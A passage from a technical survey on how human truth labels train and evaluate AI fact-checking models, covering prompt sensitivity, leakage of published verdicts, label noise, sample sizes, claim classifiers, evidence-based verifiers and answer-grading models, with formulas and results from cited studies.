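Liu mainly wanted to find out whether a model's verdicts depend on how a researcher words the question. Liu wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same PolitiFact verdict, half in a formal style and half in a conversational one, and removed as much randomness as possible from the models' answers. Depending on the pair of prompts, the models gave the same verdict on only 46 to 71 per cent of claims. Their accuracy was about 30 per cent. The average closeness of their verdicts to PolitiFact's barely changed from prompt to prompt, and Liu concluded that the models were stable but often wrong. However, they were stable only on average, because their verdicts on individual claims often changed with the prompt.

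Newer models are more consistent on true-or-false questions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models, none of them from OpenAI, with pairs of questions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated each question word for word to measure how often a model's answer changes even when the wording doesn't. Rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. The reduction was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 14 points for Magistral Small. When models rated summaries from 1 to 5, the average reduction was 18.1 points. Merging the five ratings into two removed more than half of that effect, which suggests that graded truth labels will also be more sensitive to wording than true-or-false ones.

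Larger changes to the instructions can matter more. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check whether citations are genuine. Replacing the standard prompt with one of three alternatives changed 17.4 per cent of verdicts. One of the alternatives encouraged the model to say when it was uncertain. A single change of wording could move the false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

An untrained model's accuracy varies with the prompt. A developer who tries only one careless prompt may credit training with a gain that a better prompt would have achieved. A fairer test uses several prompts, chooses the best one on a separate set of claims and reports how much the results vary. The trained model should also be tested with unfamiliar wording, because it may have learned to respond well to only one form of the question. Commercial models can also change without notice. Full Fact's *A benchmark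 for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and record whether the answers change with time or wording.

### Claims unlike those in the training data

If the developer divides a dataset into training and test claims at random, many test claims will closely resemble training claims. Politicians repeat themselves, and datasets often contain several versions of one statement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* groups such versions into families, and a developer can put each family entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Separating families still leaves other shortcuts, so a thorough test holds back whole categories of claims:

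- Topics. A model trained on claims about vaccines may learn which vaccine rumours are false without getting better at judging claims about taxes.
- Speakers. If most of a politician's claims in the training data are false, the politician's name is enough to predict many labels.
- Datasets. Usmanova and colleagues found that the best system on one set of scientific claims, with a macro F1 of 0.70, scored only 0.31 on climate claims from social media.
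- Languages. Otero expected to need millions of labels for every language, and testing a model in languages missing from its training labels would show whether that is necessary. Saju and colleagues' claims cover 30 languages.
- Dates. Claims made after the training cutoff test how a model handles events it has not read about. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on older claims to 49 per cent on newer ones.

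Splitting by date is hard because a model's knowledge may end well before its official cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on financial facts and found that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance ten quarters before its developer's stated cutoff.

A new claim may also be about old facts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory and compared the evidence with that in the published fact-check. Each model already had much of the evidence for between 17 and 29 per cent of the claims. One such claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it using two older facts, that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. When the models could search the web, every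 model did better on the claims it already had evidence for, by up to 11.3 points of macro F1.

He and colleagues call such claims contaminated, because they wanted to test how well models find new evidence. Working out that Barron Trump is too young is a legitimate success in a test of judgement. But it is little evidence of how the model would judge a report of a voting-machine error on election night, so the developer should report results for the two kinds of claim separately.

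### Published verdicts that leak into a test

Leakage occurs when a model has access to information that gives away the answers to a test. PolitiFact's verdicts are public, so a model's pretraining data may include many of them. If fine-tuning on other PolitiFact claims makes the model better at recalling those verdicts, its score will rise even if it gets no better at judging new claims.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for this kind of memory by hiding names, places and dates in AVeriTeC claims, most of which date from 2020. The model Qwen3-14B recognised 42 per cent of the true claims with these details visible and 13 per cent with them hidden. Accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 per cent, because the model called more claims false and most of the claims were false. Macro F1 showed the change more clearly, falling from 0.64 to 0.50.

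Hiding the details also makes claims harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, nobody can say whether an unnamed country has developed a new vaccine. To allow for this, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text dates from before 2018. Hiding the details made that model call more claims true, so Lu and Setiawan attribute most of Qwen's change to memory. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model and did worse than it would have by answering "false" every time.

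Web search can leak the verdict more directly. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested models on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50, but 46 per cent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim. Finding an existing fact-check does not show that the model can judge a claim nobody has checked. Evidence supplied with a dataset can also leak the verdict. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports that some evidence in a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims contained the fact-checker's analysis or the label itself.

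One remedy is to allow only documents published before the fact-check, as *PASS-FC* (2025) does. However, search engines' date filters let some later pages through, as Lu and Setiawan point out. They dated the evidence supplied with AVeriTeC and compared Qwen3-14B's verdicts with and without evidence published after each claim. The later evidence raised accuracy from 78 to 84 per cent. But for more than half of the claims they found no evidence that was clearly earlier, so the model had no evidence at all when the later evidence was removed. On the remaining claims the gain was 3.1 points, which is a better estimate of the benefit of later evidence.

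### Errors in the test labels

Even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes if some of the test labels are wrong. Suppose that claims are either true or false, a judge's real accuracy is $a$, and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong at random. The judge's verdict matches the label in two situations. Either the judge and the label are both right, which happens in $a(1-e)$ of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in $(1-a)e$ of cases. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always match. The measured accuracy is therefore

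$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If the judge is right 95 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, $m$ is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$. A perfect judge would score 90 per cent, the noise ceiling of this test. Label errors also shrink the measured difference between two models to $1-2e$ times the real difference, so with 10 per cent of labels wrong, a real gain of 3 points appears as 2.4 points.

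The developer can estimate $e$ by asking careful experts to recheck a sample of labels. If several people judged each claim, the developer can also calculate the highest score a model could be expected to get against a single judge's labels. When seven out of ten judges call a claim false, no model can predict a randomly chosen judge's label more than 70 per cent of the time. The highest expected score is the average of these limits over all the claims.

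The formula assumes that errors are random. If labellers share mistakes, a model can score above the ceiling by repeating them. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and a trained model matches 96 per cent of all the labels, it must be repeating some of the errors.

### How many claims a test needs

Small gains are easy to confuse with luck. Suppose a developer wants to tell an accuracy of 80 per cent from one of 83 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If each version of the model judges a different set of claims, the number needed in each set is

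$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.83 \times 0.17}{(0.83 - 0.80)^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two standards. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies become 74 and 76.4 per cent, and the number needed rises to about 5,100 per set.

The test can be smaller if both versions judge the same claims. A paired test uses only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which version is better. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10 per cent of claims, with the trained model right on 6.5 per cent and the untrained model right on 3.5 per cent. The developer then needs about 870 claims in total. If they disagree on 20 per cent and the gap in accuracy is still 3 percentage points, the developer needs about 1,740.

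These figures assume that the claims are independent. Ten versions of one rumour provide much less information than ten unrelated claims, so *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* treats each family of claims as a unit when it estimates uncertainty. Strict controls against leakage can also leave very few claims to test. The final comparison of six models by He and colleagues used only the 154 claims that passed all their checks for every model. With that many claims, an accuracy of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so close rankings are unreliable.

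### Claims that most people get wrong

Even a large test with no leakage can reward a model for imitating its labellers, as in the vault example. If the labellers judge 900 of 1,000 claims correctly, a model that imitates them perfectly matches all 1,000 labels, while a model that always recognises the truth matches only 900, so the usual test would rank the imitator first.

Testing on the 100 claims that the labellers got wrong would reverse that ranking, provided the developer knows the right answers from a better source. That source might be an official record, a later investigation or a repeated experiment, depending on the claim. The developer can then train a model on ordinary people's labels for other claims and see whether it follows popular opinion or the evidence on these 100. The test should also include popular beliefs that are true, because otherwise a model could do well by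 contradicting whatever most people think.

A change of official position isn't enough to settle a claim. Lu and Setiawan recall that in April 2020 Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory as false and removed posts that repeated it. In May 2021 it allowed them again because the theory had begun to attract serious attention. The reversal didn't establish whether the claim was true, so it gives a developer no correct label. Well-known misconceptions do have settled answers, but models have probably read the corrections many times. The most useful cases are therefore recent claims that most people got wrong and that evidence settled after the model's training cutoff. For these, the developer may need to supply the evidence that was available at the time.

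## Classifying claims, with and without evidence

The most direct way to use truth labels is to train a classifier, a model that reads a claim and gives a probability for each possible verdict. A claim-only classifier receives the claim and perhaps the speaker's name. An evidence-based verifier also receives documents and judges whether they support the claim. The simplest use of the dataset of labelled sentences and paragraphs that Otero proposed would be to train a claim-only classifier.

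### From a claim to a probability for each verdict

Suppose a classifier uses PolitiFact's six verdicts. For each claim it calculates six scores, $s_1$ to $s_6$, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the human label $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy. For a single claim, this is

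$$L = -\log p_y$$

If the label is Half True and the classifier gives Half True a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Raising that probability to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.69. If several judges labelled the claim and disagreed, the developer can use $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ instead, where $q_k$ is the share of judges who chose verdict $k$. This loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the judges' shares.

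A classifier can reduce its loss substantially before it learns anything about truth. If 90 per cent of the training claims are false, a classifier that gives "true" and "false" equal probabilities has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives "false" a probability of 0.9 for every claim has an average loss of 0.33. To do better, it has to find features that separate true claims from false ones, and the wording may not contain any. "Unemployment fell last month" is true in some months and false in others. Given only the claim and no other information about the economy, a classifier can only learn how often such statements are true.

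Ordinary cross-entropy also treats the six verdicts as unrelated categories. Suppose the label is Mostly True and two classifiers both give it a probability of 0.4. One gives the other 0.6 to Half True, and the other gives it to False. Both have a loss of 0.92, although the second is much further from the label. A version for ordered labels replaces the choice among six verdicts with five yes-or-no questions: is the claim truer than Pants on Fire, truer than False, and so on up to Mostly True? If the verdicts run from 1 (Pants on Fire) to 6 (True), the loss is

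$$L_{\text{ordered}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} \Big[ \mathbf{1}(y > k) \log c_k + \mathbf{1}(y \leq k) \log (1 - c_k) \Big], \qquad c_k = \sum_{j > k} p_j$$

Here $c_k$ is the probability that the verdict is higher than $k$, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first classifier is uncertain on only one of the five questions, so its loss is still 0.92. The second gives the wrong answer more than half the probability on three of them, and its loss rises to 2.75.

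This method needs labels that form a single scale. Developers would benefit from first merging Pants on Fire with False, as Sahitaj and colleagues did. A verdict such as "not enough evidence" does not fit on the scale, so datasets that use it generally need ordinary cross-entropy.

### How far wording alone goes

The main test of claim-only classifiers is LIAR, a dataset that William Yang Wang published in 2017. It contains 12,836 short statements, each labelled with one of PolitiFact's six verdicts. Wang's best model, a neural network that combined the statement with details such as the speaker's party, classified 27.4 per cent of statements correctly, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing.

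Later models that used more information from outside the statement did better, but accuracy from the text alone has hardly improved. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine older types of classifier on the text alone, and the best accuracy on the six verdicts was 26.2 per cent. They then grouped True, Mostly True and Half True as real and the rest as fake. On these two classes, a linear classifier reached 62.4 per cent, slightly above the 62.0 per cent an earlier study reported for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

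The linear classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a statement. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "wages rose while unemployment fell" from "unemployment rose while wages fell". RoBERTa takes word order and context into account but did no better, which suggests that they gave it little extra information about the verdict.

Newer training runs have produced similar scores. Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST AGENTS*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT to sort LIAR statements into two classes, and reported accuracies of 64.1 per cent for RoBERTa and 65.2 per cent for BERT. (They also report a macro F1 of 0.726 for both models, which can't be right, because with two classes macro F1 is never higher than accuracy.) LIAR's test set has 1,283 statements, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which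 makes the trained models hard to rank. Answering "real" every time would probably score in the fifties, since 53 per cent of claims belong to that class in the larger PolitiFact collection that Sahitaj and colleagues assembled.

Hasan and colleagues describe the limit on six verdicts as a weighted F1 of 0.32. This measure averages the F1 scores for each verdict, weighted by how common the verdict is. Several models have a weighted F1 well above their accuracy. AdaBoost, for example, has a weighted F1 of 0.323 and an accuracy of 23.0 per cent. Such a gap is possible, but Hasan and colleagues do not explain it, so the accuracies are a safer guide.

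Some of Hasan and colleagues' classifiers fitted their training data almost perfectly but did much worse on new statements. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the right verdict for 99.9 per cent of its training statements and 24.9 per cent of new ones. Extra Trees, another tree-based model, scored 99.8 and 25.7 per cent. AdaBoost scored only 23.6 per cent even on its training data. To check whether the rarer verdicts had too few examples, the researchers generated synthetic ones until all six verdicts were equally common, but performance did not improve.

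### Shortcuts and the speaker's record

Hasan and colleagues take the gap between training and test accuracy as evidence of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that correlate with the right answer in one dataset but have no real connection to it. Their results show memorisation more clearly than shortcuts. They did not examine which words their models relied on, and a large enough set of decision trees can memorise even randomly assigned labels.

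An ordinary test exposes a model that has memorised its training statements, because they don't help it judge new ones. But a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well as long as the test claims come from the same source as the training claims. Hasan and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that classifiers memorise how truthful particular people tend to be.

A classifier can score well using only speakers' records, without any ability to judge what they say. Suppose PolitiFact has checked 100 claims by each of two politicians and found 80 of the first politician's claims false, compared with 30 of the second's. A classifier that learns only these records gives every claim by the first politician a 20 per cent probability of being true, and every claim by the second a 70 per cent probability. If their new claims follow the same pattern, its accuracy is 75 per cent, its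 AUROC is 0.75 and its calibration is perfect. Yet among claims by either politician alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same probability, so it is useless for deciding which of that politician's claims to believe.

Sahitaj and colleagues show how much such background information can help. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model with 395 million parameters, to sort PolitiFact claims into five verdicts. They first gave it the claim alone, then added the setting in which it was made, then the speaker, and finally search results. They also tested several sizes of the language model Llama without fine-tuning, giving each model one worked example in the prompt. The figures are accuracies.

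| Information supplied | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | Llama 3.3 70B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 29.6% | – | – |
| Claim and setting | 33.8% | – | – |
| Claim, setting and speaker | 35.0% | 29.3% | 35.7% |
| Claim, setting, speaker and search results | 39.2% | 33.9% | 40.5% |

Answering "False" every time would score about 29 per cent, since 29.3 per cent of the claims have that verdict. ModernBERT did hardly better than that when given only the claim. Adding whether the politician spoke in an interview or a speech raised its score by 4.2 points, and adding the politician's identity raised it by another 1.2. Neither detail is evidence about the claim itself. A reader can reasonably use such details to decide how suspicious to be before checking, but a model that relies on them will misjudge true claims from unreliable speakers.

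The table also allows a fairly direct comparison between training on human labels and using a larger model. With the same information, the fine-tuned model clearly outperformed an untuned model about 20 times its size and did about as well as one nearly 180 times its size. The labels therefore helped, though a much larger model could make up for not having them.

### Large models that nobody trained for the task

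People often judge a claim from its text alone when they know the subject, so the low scores on LIAR don't show that this is impossible. A large language model has knowledge from pretraining, so it can use the text in ways that a word-counting classifier can't.

The supplement to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* contains a useful test. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-5.4 to rate 2,159 PolitiFact claims from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), with no web search and no training on PolitiFact's labels for this task. Both models' average ratings fell in the right order:

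| PolitiFact verdict | Number of claims | GPT-5.4 mini, average | GPT-5.4, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

These are averages, and the models' ratings of individual claims were less reliable. The researchers counted a claim as misleading if GPT-5.4 rated it above 0.742. This rule correctly classified 91 per cent of the false and mostly false claims and 66 per cent of the true and mostly true ones. Those rates imply that the model cleared about 310 claims, of which only about 130 were true or mostly true. Its accuracy works out at roughly 88 per cent, lower than the 91 per cent it would have scored by calling every claim misleading, although it could clearly tell the two groups apart.

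The researchers used PolitiFact's verdicts to choose the threshold. A threshold at the middle of the scale would have worked badly for GPT-5.4, which gave even mostly true claims an average score of 0.55. If a model already separates true claims from false ones, human labels can help by showing where to set the threshold, which takes far fewer labels than teaching the model about the claims. But the researchers measured the results on the same claims they used to choose the threshold, so the results may look slightly too good.

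GPT-5.4's results are not directly comparable with those on LIAR. It was tested on claims from 2022 to 2024, none of which has the awkward verdict Half True, and its pretraining data may have included PolitiFact's verdicts. On LIAR itself, Gaddam and colleagues measured 58.0 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano, a small untuned model, about seven points below fine-tuned BERT. Fine-tuning can beat zero-shot use when the untuned model is weak, but this comparison does not show how much the same labels would improve a model such as GPT-5.4.

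Degrees of truth were much harder for earlier models. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models, all available by early 2025, to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts or answer that they lacked information. Without search, the standard models had macro F1 scores between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o classified 27 per cent of claims correctly, no better than Wang's network had done on LIAR eight years earlier. Models that reasoned at length before answering gained little, although one of them, OpenAI's o1, had the highest score without search, 0.38.

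### Evidence that contains the answer

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models evidence. They had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 of PolitiFact's articles and stored the summaries in a searchable database. For each claim, a program found the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90, and the average improvement across models was 233 per cent.

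Much of the gain came from looking up verdicts, because the database contained a summary of the fact-check for nearly every claim in the test, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three results for 96 per cent of claims. It came first for at least half of all claims, so a simple program could have answered those correctly by copying the verdict from the top result.

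Lookup can be difficult for a model, which has to recognise which of several summaries concerns the claim. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached a macro F1 of only 0.38 with three or six summaries and 0.44 with nine. Lookup is useful because politicians repeat claims that fact-checkers have already examined, but it doesn't work for new claims, which have no published verdict.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by their access to the right information rather than their ability to reason about it. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because the summaries included verdicts that a model could copy without reasoning about the evidence. Removing the verdicts, and any sentences that gave them away, would have made it a better test.

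Sahitaj and colleagues came closer to such a test. They searched the web for each claim, kept the first ten results and excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any snippet that contained words such as "fact-check" or "debunk". This evidence raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 4.8 points and that of ModernBERT by 4.2 (see table). The search was basic, since it used each claim as the query and returned short snippets instead of whole pages. It also had no cut-off date, so one claim from June 2017 came with results from 2020 and 2022, by which time Sarah Palin had testified in court about the matter. Evidence available when the claims were made may therefore have helped less, although a more careful search might have found better evidence.

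### Searching for evidence on AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC, which several experiments in the previous section used, is the main dataset for testing more careful searches. It labels 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". For each claim, annotators wrote questions and answered them from web pages, so the dataset records which evidence led to the verdict.

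Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, describe a system that works through the stages of a human fact-check. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small language model that they did not fine-tune for the task. If the claim is that Joe Biden voted for the Iraq War, the system proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes search queries about different aspects of the claim.
2. A search engine finds pages published before the claim's recorded publication date.
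3. The model summarises what each page contributes and discards the irrelevant ones.
4. It combines the summaries into a single analysis and decides whether to search again.
5. It chooses a verdict and explains it.

Without evidence, Qwen3-4B classified 52.0 per cent of 500 AVeriTeC claims correctly, and the much larger GPT-4o classified 53.2 per cent correctly. Both did worse than always answering "refuted", which would have scored 61.0 per cent. With ClaimCheck's search and analysis, Qwen3-4B reached 76.4 per cent. The developers did not fine-tune it on any of AVeriTeC's 3,068 training claims, so the 24-point gain came from evidence and instructions. However, some of the evidence may have come from pages that revealed the verdict and that the date filter missed.

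When Putta and colleagues ran the system on 100 claims with the model's intermediate reasoning switched off, it got 54 per cent right, compared with 75 per cent when it could reason at every stage. Results from 100 claims are imprecise, but a 21-point difference is unlikely to be luck. Without reasoning, the small model seems to have made little use of the pages it found. A version of Qwen3 with eight times as many parameters scored 76 per cent on a sample of the same size, so extra knowledge stored in the model made little difference once it could search.

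Irrelevant evidence can be worse than none. Gaddam and colleagues built a system that divided claim extraction, search and judgement among several models. It searched a limited collection of Wikipedia pages, news articles and government documents, which often had nothing about the political claims in LIAR. The system answered "uncertain" for about 70 per cent of them. Its accuracy was 52.0 per cent if "uncertain" counts as "true" and 48.5 per cent if it counts as "false". Both figures were lower than the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, which judged the claims without evidence. Answering "uncertain" may be sensible when evidence is missing, but it did not help the system tell true claims from false ones.

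### Labels that teach a model to use evidence

Human labels can also train an evidence-based verifier. The loss has the same form as before, except that the model now calculates the probability of each verdict from both the claim $C$ and the evidence $E$:

$$L = -\sum_{(C,E,y)} \log P(y \mid C, E)$$

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned and untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned on FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. They tested the models on other FEVER claims and on three datasets not used in training: SciFact (claims from research), Climate-FEVER (climate claims) and Check-COVID (claims about COVID-19). Each model received sentences that included the relevant evidence, and had to give a verdict and cite the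 sentences that justified it.

| Test set | Untuned | Standard fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that also used claims without their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| SciFact | 82.7% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 87.9% | 88.9% |

Standard fine-tuning improved accuracy on all four datasets, by 5 to 15 points. But Deng and colleagues suspected that the model was not relying on the evidence, so they removed the sentences it had cited and asked again. A model that relies on its evidence should then answer that it doesn't have enough information. In one case, an earlier Llama model had correctly accepted the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Without the supporting sentence, it gave the same verdict and cited an irrelevant one.

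They measured this reliance by comparing accuracy before the removal, $a_0$, with accuracy after it, $a_1$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

A model scores 100 per cent if it always drops its verdict when the evidence is removed. On FEVER the untuned model scored 44 per cent and the model with standard fine-tuning scored 11 per cent. Training on labels had made the verdicts more accurate but less dependent on the evidence. This may be partly because Deng and colleagues excluded claims labelled "not enough information" from both training and testing, so standard fine-tuning taught the model that this answer is never right. That would have raised its accuracy, since the untuned model lost points whenever it gave the answer, and would also explain why the fine-tuned model kept its verdicts without evidence.

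Deng and colleagues' own method, REAL, corrects this by training the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the human label, and once without the evidence and with the label "not enough information". Sensitivity on FEVER rose to 99 per cent, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The last column of the table is therefore a better estimate of how much the labels taught the model about reading evidence, at about 13 points on FEVER and between 5 and 7 on the other datasets. Standard fine-tuning had appeared to add 15 points on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources, but much of that gain probably came from learning to give a definite answer every time.

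The labels also have to identify the right evidence. Deng and colleagues calculated a stricter accuracy that requires the correct verdict and at least one correct evidence sentence. On SciFact, standard fine-tuning lowered it from 78 to 69 per cent, even though the verdicts improved. FEVER's annotators had marked enough sentences to justify each verdict, but not every sentence that could. Deng and colleagues had three other language models look for the missing ones, and with these additions REAL reached 85 per cent. They trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two between versions may be chance, but REAL's gains over the untuned model are larger and appear on all four datasets. Qwen-2.5-7B also improved on all four with REAL, by between 7 and 16 points.

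A few hundred labels can make a noticeable difference in a specialised field. Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, built a system that retrieves sentences from medical abstracts and has a large language model write a justification. A much smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, then gives the verdict. They compared this smaller model with and without fine-tuning:

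| Dataset | Training claims | Test claims | Macro F1, untuned | Macro F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthFC | 451 | 151 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| BioASQ-7b | 447 | 150 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| SciFact | 809 | 300 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The improvement on HealthFC, a set of health questions that people search for online, is large enough to take seriously. The smaller improvement on BioASQ-7b could be due to chance, because it was measured on only 150 test claims.

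Both comparisons include SciFact. Deng and colleagues' models scored about 90 per cent when they were given the relevant research abstract. Barone and colleagues' system had to find its own evidence, and its macro F1 was 0.61. The scores are hard to compare directly because the measures differ and only the second system also had to recognise claims with too little evidence. Even so, the gap suggests that a model trained to read evidence well can still fail when it doesn't have the right evidence.

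### Which part each supplies

A classifier trained on old verdicts may have learned that most viral claims about voting machines are false. If a machine in a Michigan county fails on election night, the classifier will probably label a report of the failure false. To do better, it needs evidence from that county, such as a statement from the county clerk.

Once the clerk's statement exists, the labels become more useful. The model has to recognise that the statement concerns the same county and machines and contradicts the claim, and that a report about a different election does not contradict it. Training on Wikipedia claims led to gains on science and COVID-19, which shows that these skills carry over from one subject to another. Labels can also teach a model to withhold a verdict if the training data includes claims without adequate evidence.

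Models cannot yet reproduce fine grades of truth reliably, even with human labels and evidence. With thousands of labels and ten search results per claim, ModernBERT still chose the wrong verdict from five options about 60 per cent of the time. Some of those errors reflect poor evidence, but people also find the grades hard to reproduce and disagree most in the middle of the scale.

The contents of the dataset Otero proposes therefore matter at least as much as its size. Her analysts look for evidence before they rate a statement. If the dataset keeps only the statement and its score, a model trained on it has to infer the reasons for the score from the wording, and results on LIAR show that the wording gives little information. Keeping the evidence and the date as well means the same human work can teach a model something it can use on the next day's news.

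## Learning to grade answers and state confidence

Developers can also train a model on questions and answers, with a label for whether each answer is correct. The model learns to predict the label, or to give the probability that the answer is correct. A chatbot trained this way on its own answers could warn users when it is likely to be wrong.

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a claim classifier, but with only two verdicts, right and wrong. Although the labels have no degrees, this loss teaches a model degrees of confidence. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 answers, 70 of which are correct. If it gives each answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, its average loss is 0.76. If it gives each 0.7, the loss falls to 0.61, the lowest possible when all 100 get the same probability.

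### GPT-judge

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) trained an early model of this kind, GPT-judge, to score answers to their own test. The test has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

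Rating answers by hand was slow, so the researchers fine-tuned a smaller version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to do it. They trained it on about 6,900 true and false reference answers they had written and about 15,500 model answers that people had rated. GPT-judge matched human ratings 90 to 96 per cent of the time on answers from models left out of its training. It matched them 90 per cent of the time on answers from UnifiedQA, a model family with a different design and a very different answering style, even when all the model answers in its training came from GPT models.

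GPT-judge reproduced human labels well, but on a narrow task. Its training data included reference answers to the same 817 questions it was tested on, so it could score well by comparing each new answer with what it had learned about that question. It was less useful on the human participant's answers, where its accuracy was 89.5 per cent. The researchers had rated 94 per cent of those answers true, so labelling every answer "true" would have been more accurate.

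### Cues in the wording of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which originally offered one correct answer and several incorrect ones. Some incorrect answers could be ruled out just by comparing the options. If one says that Jesus turned water into wine and another says that water can be turned into wine, the first implies the second, so the first cannot be the only correct answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6 per cent accuracy without seeing the question. The test's creators responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers only one correct and one incorrect answer.

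The new version also has cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without showing it the question, and it chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect knowledge rather than cues, because an answer such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" is a complete claim that a model can judge without the question.

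Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a classifier that had no factual knowledge and received only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length and the variety of its vocabulary. The classifier labelled 68.9 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Negation mattered most, because the questions concern misconceptions and the right answer is often "No". Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent.

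A model trained on such answers may learn to judge style instead of truth. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* describes a test on 131 new questions with the style cues reversed, so that the false answers open with "No", hedge or run longer, and the true ones are bare assertions. After training on TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 26.7 per cent on them, far worse than guessing. The researchers then removed the pairs of answers that most reinforced the cues. Training on the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs raised Llama's score to 45.0 per cent. Five of the nine classifier types improved significantly, but cleaning the data made no clear difference on ordinary factual questions.

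### Training models to grade their own answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to estimate whether their own answers were correct. They used six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 existing datasets. They then tested them on MMLU, a collection of questions in 57 subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options.

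They compared three ways of training:

- Probe leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on its internal activations.
- LoRA trains the same kind of network but also adjusts the language model, by adding a small number of trainable parameters.
- LoRA + Prompt adjusts the language model in the same way, but asks it in words whether the answer is correct and trains it to choose "yes" or "no".

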